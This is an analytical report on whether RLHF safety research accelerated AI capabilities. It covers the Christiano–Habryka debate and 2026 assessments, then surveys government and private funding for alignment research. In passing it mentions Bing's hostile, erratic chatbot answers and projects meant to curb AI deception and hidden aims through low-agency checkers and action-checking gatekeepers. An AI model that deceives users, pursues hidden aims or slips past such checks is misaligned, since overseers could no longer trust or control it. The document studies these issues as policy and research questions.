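Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have helped much. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more abruptly once they noticed. Safety advocates call this stored-up potential for sudden progress an "overhang". He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If so, losing a month in 2018 does less harm than losing a month once such systems exist.

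Christiano still doesn't treat all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants each project to show that it addresses an important failure, such as models giving wrong answers that people can't easily check.

He made a larger concession in the comments, where he said that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected some of them to give interesting results with a much smaller model, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked meanwhile on ideas better suited to small models. This weakens his case considerably, because an earlier start on the follow-up work was one of the main benefits he claimed.

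### The argument over $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the opposing case in the comments on Christiano's essay. He estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that about half of that could vary with circumstances, and that the success or failure of products explained half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the part that depended on products, and 2–5% of all investment. Christiano said he could probably agree with that.

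The two then converted money into time. The table shows how much sooner each thought powerful AI would arrive.

| What caused the acceleration | Who made the estimate | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more total investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
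| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka gave two reasons for his higher figure. He guessed that each dollar of the new money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than the average figure suggests. After news of ChatGPT's user numbers, he raised his estimate of its impact by another 50%.

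These are all guesses, and they depend heavily on how long the extra investment lasts. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more investment for one year would make later systems arrive about one to two and a half weeks sooner. Under the same assumption, an increase lasting ten years would make them arrive 10 to 26 weeks sooner. Diminishing returns would reduce both figures.

The total is also uncertain. Another commenter thought the major companies could not usefully spend anything like $200 billion in 2023, and suggested about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 20% of that.

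Christiano also objected that Habryka's method gave ChatGPT too much credit. GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI all affected investment, and crediting each with a large share could count the same money several times. But a commenter pointed out that causes can overlap. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, the whole company depended on each of them.

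Gan's model of computing power gives a rough estimate of how much these delays might matter. In that model, bringing every later milestone forward by three months raises hazard by about 29%. At the same rate, one to four weeks would raise it by 2–8%, and 8 to 16 weeks by 17–37%. RLHF would have had to improve safety enough to offset its share of that increase. If Christiano is right that early weeks matter less than late ones, the figures should be lower.

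### Comparing chatbots with and without RLHF

RLHF's share of the blame depends on how successful ChatGPT would have been without it. Christiano thought ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

The closest comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models OpenAI offered to software developers. OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second using full RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the difference was real but modest. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another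 commenter had been unimpressed by 002's conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

This comparison has several problems:

- Human ratings had already shaped 002, so the comparison leaves out much of what human feedback contributed.
- OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods between the two models.
- Standard tests measure typical answers, while a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot also worries about its worst ones.
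- OpenAI released 003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so nobody could see whether it would have become popular without the chat interface.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, seemed to support Habryka's argument. It soon became known for hostile and erratic answers. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell.

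Bing is weak evidence, though, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. One commenter thought the company had trained it badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that 002 and an early Google chatbot did not, even though neither of those used RLHF. Bing also searched the web, so users could publish pages designed to provoke it. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause but doubted it, and offered to bet that more training of the same kind would not fix the problem. In 2026, Ngo stated as fact that Bing was trained without RLHF, but gave no new evidence.

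Ngo also cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. He says OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good answers. But the headline result of Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, so it combines the benefits of RLHF and of imitating good answers, and can't show whether imitation alone would have been enough.

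One commenter guessed that RLHF may do little more than imitation to improve a model's good answers, but much more to prevent bad ones. This fits most of this evidence. If the guess is right, RLHF sped up AI mainly by making companies willing to release chatbots, much as fixing the dangerous house-cleaning robot would make its maker willing to sell it.

### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI, but Christiano doubted this.

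Habryka said he would find the claim more convincing if companies without links to Christiano's group had started their own RLHF teams. The early history offers little evidence of this. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. At DeepMind, according to Ngo, Irving helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to fail but later said that a real chatbot needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind therefore learned about RLHF from an overlapping group of people, and their experience does not show what would have happened without that group. But several teams were already training models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning, so a usable chatbot might have been developed another way.

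The date of RLHF's development matters more than whether it was inevitable. If safety researchers had not worked on RLHF and a company had developed it in mid-2023, once it was worth money, ChatGPT would have come only about eight months later, but safety researchers would have lost several years of experience with the method. Christiano makes this kind of argument when he says his team did the work before it was commercially important. This is his best reply to Habryka, but it works only if those early years were useful, and he concedes that much of the follow-up work had to wait for better models.

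The same assumption about what others would have done must apply to both benefits and harms. If somebody else would soon have produced RLHF, the early work did little for either safety research or the race. A commenter on Ngo's essay called counting only the good effects "a kind of accounting fraud".

### Weeks gained and competitors added

Habryka worried more about the new competitors than about the lost weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI developers of the time, and thought that regulation would be harder to pass once both were committed to AI. Christiano also suggested that new entrants might matter more than the change in timing.

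The race models support this concern. In Gan's race model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four, so the hazard more than doubles. At the rate calculated above, even Habryka's 16 weeks would raise the hazard by much less. So if ChatGPT brought one or two lasting competitors into the race, they could matter more than all the time it saved.

It is hard to say how many it brought in. Google was already training large language models, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI. The extra attention could also have helped safety. Another commenter argued that large companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden progress could make the public more willing to support regulation.

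### Assessments from 2026

Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He is not confident that this was bad for the world, because he does not trust anyone, including himself, to predict effects on that scale. His main complaint is that safety researchers could always find an argument for doing what they already wanted to do. Each could say that someone else would do the work anyway, but at the leading companies that person was often another safety researcher using the same excuse.

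He is especially critical of the overhang argument. Safety advocates used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, higher investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The strongest remaining candidate for that limit was the supply of chips. But many of these advocates, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, in which case a shortage of chips would not limit its progress.

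Investment has also kept growing. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but there is no sign that early spending used up the room for later growth.

In the comments on Ngo's essay, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, and accepted many of Ngo's examples of safety research that made AI more commercially valuable. But he still considered RLHF the right first step, because researchers can't tell whether a more complex method works until they have tried the simple one. He thought progress on alignment would almost inevitably help sell AI, since many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults, though he wrote that companies compete mainly on how intelligent their models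 are.

He also wanted Ngo to count the benefits. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and many reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. Ngo replied that most of this was good luck. Without a way to separate luck from the results of safety research, neither of them can say whether RLHF lowered net risk.

Irving has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thinks the arguments for doing this work are correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

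### What alignment researchers think

Most alignment researchers seem willing to accept some capability spillover. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), about 125 alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability of advancing capabilities". They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see safety and capability work as incompatible. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so their tolerance for spillover did not come from a general wish for faster progress.

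AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, suggests that respondents thought capability research was already moving too fast for safety work to add much. But the survey did not ask for their reasons. They may instead have expected some spillover and judged the safety benefits worth it.

The statement was also very broad. Almost any useful research might advance capabilities, so someone could reject a complete ban and still think that RLHF did more harm than good. Two respondents found the questions on this subject unclear.

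The sample may not represent the field either. AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong and a related forum, and one reader who quit the survey partway through suspected that busy senior researchers had done the same. The company replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. But even a representative sample would consist of people who had chosen to do alignment research and so had a personal reason to believe that its side effects were acceptable.

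## What governments have funded and the reasons they gave

Most alignment researchers accept that their work may also advance capabilities to some extent, but a government that pays for the work can set stricter terms. Britain and the United States have published budgets, selection criteria and reasons for funding AI safety research. These documents are good evidence of what officials hoped to achieve, but not of whether the research reduced risk.

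### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund with just over £15 million. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offered most projects £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power from Amazon. Universities, non-profit groups and companies could apply.

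The fund combined public and private money from the start. Anthropic, Amazon and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences contributed, and Canada took part through the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

Successful applicants could also get venture capital to speed up "commercial alignment solutions". But investors back products that customers will pay for, so this work is the most likely to go ahead without public help.

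The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, bringing the total funding to £27 million. The average grant was £450,000 if all of that money went to the 60 projects.

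OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make artificial general intelligence safe, and that it wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading developers. The gift adds to safety research only if OpenAI did not cut its own safety work to pay for it.

AISI described three of the projects in detail:

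- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget. They want a more systematic way to balance capability against safety.
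- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They hope to steer training towards aligned models and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said at the time that a second round would open that summer. It later wrote on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

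The 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded could help someone measure additionality, meaning how much research happens only because of a grant, much as Bajgar and Srholec did with Czech companies. If most of the unfunded applicants did the research anyway, the grants to similar projects probably added little.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, runs a larger programme on formal verification called *Safeguarded AI*. It has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

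ARIA's original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in settings such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against those guarantees. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for proofs. Second, international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

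ARIA adds that events disproved its original hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that go through it, whereas secure software is harder to attack with any AI system.

The change took money away from the part of the programme closest to capability research, although ARIA made it for other reasons. The new tools could still advance capabilities somewhat. They are meant to let large groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct, which would make those agents more valuable. A program that checks proofs can also score an agent's attempts, and developers could use those scores to train stronger agents. ARIA's funded tools are open source or permissively licensed by default, so any developer could use them this way.

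ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The average of £2.75 million per project is about six times the Alignment Project's. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists further cybersecurity funding as open. ARIA reviews applications every quarter but may make no awards in a given round.

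### Two American approaches

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, started earlier. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Only American universities and non-profits could apply. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed $5 million. It could observe the review of proposals, but its employees could not take part in any proposal, and NSF made the decisions.

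In its first awards, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Many concerned robots, self-driving vehicles or power systems. One project, at Harvard, aimed to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for safety research. It recommended that DARPA, the military research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived by AGORA). The plan set no budget for the programme. It separately asked for investment in new approaches that would advance AI capabilities.

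Korpan objects in *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* that the plan gave NSF a long list of tasks while the administration was "gutting" the agency. If so, new safety research at NSF may replace other research instead of adding to it, and a developer's costs fall only when someone pays for the work.

### The British plan of October 2026

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

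The plan also included £165 million for protecting against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for other cyber defences. These three items and the one described earlier total £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put all the listed AI spending at £621 million, including money for British AI companies and chip design.

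Most of the £415 million pays for defences that would limit the damage if someone misused AI or an AI system got out of control, rather than for making AI systems themselves safer. The £65 million for tracking diseases and developing medical countermeasures, for example, should add little or nothing to AI capability. It could still lead to risk compensation, because a developer may be more willing to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology if the country can stop an outbreak.

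OpenAI and Anthropic together promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million, mostly as credit for using their models. The government is spending half that amount, £100 million, on the laboratory. The companies' support will help British scientists, but it also gives both companies an important new user.

### Five reasons for paying

**Markets underfund the work.** The public-good argument for safety subsidies hardly appears in these documents. ARIA came closest when it said that "very little R&D effort" had gone into methods that give quantitative safety guarantees. This shows neglect, but it doesn't show that companies failed to invest because others would share the benefit. According to Ammann, ARIA also expects its programmes to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That is a test of additionality (whether the work would happen without the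 funding), which matters more for a subsidy than whether the market has failed in general.

**The risk is severe.** The UK government warned that a failure to control future systems would have "profound implications for global safety and security". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the AI minister said that failures or misuse could have far more serious consequences as systems act with less supervision. Severity is a reason to spend more on whatever works, but it doesn't help a funder choose between research projects.

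One reason governments gave for funding safety research is that it lags behind capability. ARIA wrote that people's ability to verify AI-written software "has not kept up" with how fast AI can write it. The UK government called current methods of training and control "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". A funder who gives this reason should care whether the research also advances capabilities, because the gap closes only if safety advances faster.

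**The state needs its own expertise.** The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving AI agents to unfold faster than the incidents governments usually handle, and says that preparing for one requires "new expertise and capabilities". HM Treasury wants the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". Developers' research can't fully replace this expertise, because a government needs people who can check what the developers say. But AISI says its more than 100 technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so building the state's expertise has taken some away from developers.

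One reason given for funding safety is that it builds trust, which speeds adoption. HM Treasury promised that its security measures would "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". Ammann says one downside of weak verification is that there are useful applications "we fail to adopt because the trust is not there". The American plan, in AGORA's copy of the text, justified research on interpretability and control on the grounds that it would help the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security.

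The UK government also linked AI security to economic growth when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* likewise linked a £5 million AISI fund to public confidence in AI and greater adoption of it.

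### When faster adoption makes a race worse

The last reason governments gave for funding safety research is that it complements capability. If people trust AI systems, they use them more, and the economy gains. In a race between developers, the same effect can do harm, because higher sales give them more money for the next model and more reason to build it first.

Whether adoption speeds up a race depends on who gets the extra income. In Gan's race model, the prize for winning starts at half of the industry's total value, and a company waits another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%.

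Suppose that greater trust in AI increases the industry's value by a quarter. If the winner gets all of the increase, the prize grows from 50% to 60% of the total. Gan's formula then gives a required reduction of about 9.8%, so companies are less willing to wait. If the companies share the increase whoever wins, the prize falls to 40% of the total and the required reduction to about 6.8%. They are more willing to wait in this case because they would lose more in a catastrophe and winning matters less.

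Published safety methods and open tools make the second outcome more likely, because every developer can use them to win customers' trust. The first outcome is more likely if customers want only the most capable system that is safe enough.

A programme's effect on a race also depends on how much adoption it causes. ARIA is looking for uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, such as balancing energy grids. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers and their investors spend on AI, so it would probably do little to speed up a race.

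The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the statement that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A better method of control would let the armed forces use AI systems that are now too unpredictable. Net risk might not rise if the new method made those systems no more dangerous than those already in use. But a rival country could respond by deploying its own systems sooner, with or without the same controls.

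### Rules on advancing capability

Among these programmes, NSF's call came closest to setting a rule on capability. NSF would not fund proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, it would have excluded a project to make self-driving cars safer only by making their vision systems more accurate.

NSF's rule guards against safetywashing by excluding research where safety improves as a result of greater capability. It does not limit safety research that also advances capabilities. RLHF, for example, would probably have passed because it trains a model directly on what people prefer, and it made models much more useful.

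NSF also excluded research on protecting AI systems from adversaries, which would probably have ruled out much work on jailbreaks. In the benchmark studies, resistance to jailbreaks has little connection with general capability, so the exclusion made some of the research with the least apparent spillover ineligible.

The UK AI Security Institute judged first-stage applications to the Alignment Project on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria specifically concerns the research's effect on AI capabilities, though a reviewer could have considered that effect under relevance.

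In one of the winning projects, Silverstein and Ganguli will also test whether a change to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If the change reduced the computation needed by a fifth, a developer could do 25% more training on the same chips. The project may still be worth funding, because more predictable training could be a large gain for safety. A funder would have to weigh that gain against the advance in capabilities, and AISI's published criteria do not include that comparison.

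Private funders can be more specific. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credit for the AI company's model-training service. It suggests, but does not require, studying whether training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as finding and fixing security flaws, while "minimally improving offensive ones". This topic reflects the fact that some capability gains are much more dangerous than others, which a general ban on spillover would not account for.

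NSF already required applicants to plan how they would test their safety methods, and it returned proposals that lacked such a plan without reviewing them. A funder could add standard capability tests to that requirement at little cost, and would then learn something about how much each project advances capabilities.

### Public money beside private money

In July 2026, Resolution, a non-profit group about a month old, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a larger sum than most of these public programmes. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group will use the money to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an "even footing with the frontier labs". In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive calls the grant the funder's largest for technical AI safety.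 It is 32 times what Coefficient Giving gave to NSF's programme.

Other private support is also substantial. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that one safety research group received in 2025. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the chip company's five-year pledge to provide computing power, rather than cash, through British cloud companies.

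The table converts pounds at about $1.33. Its rows can't be added together, because ARIA also contributed to the Alignment Project.

| Funding | Amount | In dollars | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's safety programme | $20 million, including $5 million of private money | $20 million | 2023–24, archived |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | $36 million | Launched July 2025, similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
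| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $79 million | Mid-2024 to late 2027 |
| Additional money for AISI | £120 million | $160 million | Announced October 2026 |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | More than $30 million | Committed in 2025 |
| Resolution | $160 million | $160 million | Announced July 2026 |
| Nvidia's computing power | $250 million | $250 million | Announced October 2026, over five years |

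With this much private money available, a good project that fails to get a government grant has a better chance of finding support elsewhere, so public funding makes less difference to work that private funders like. The effect may be limited because the Resolution grant goes mostly to one organisation, with only a small budget for passing money on to others.

The terms of the grant also suggest that money is not the only constraint. Resolution will receive $108 million for certain, but the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

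These sums are hard to compare with what the leading developers spend. Anthropic has estimated that 6% of its research computing power goes to safety, but that figure does not give an amount and excludes salaries.

Governments spend far more on AI in general than on AI safety. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* announced £1.6 billion for AI from the country's main public research funder by the end of the decade, about 13 times the £120 million of new money for AISI. That £120 million is about 0.004% of the UK's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, far below the 1% or more that came out best in most of Jones's simulations.
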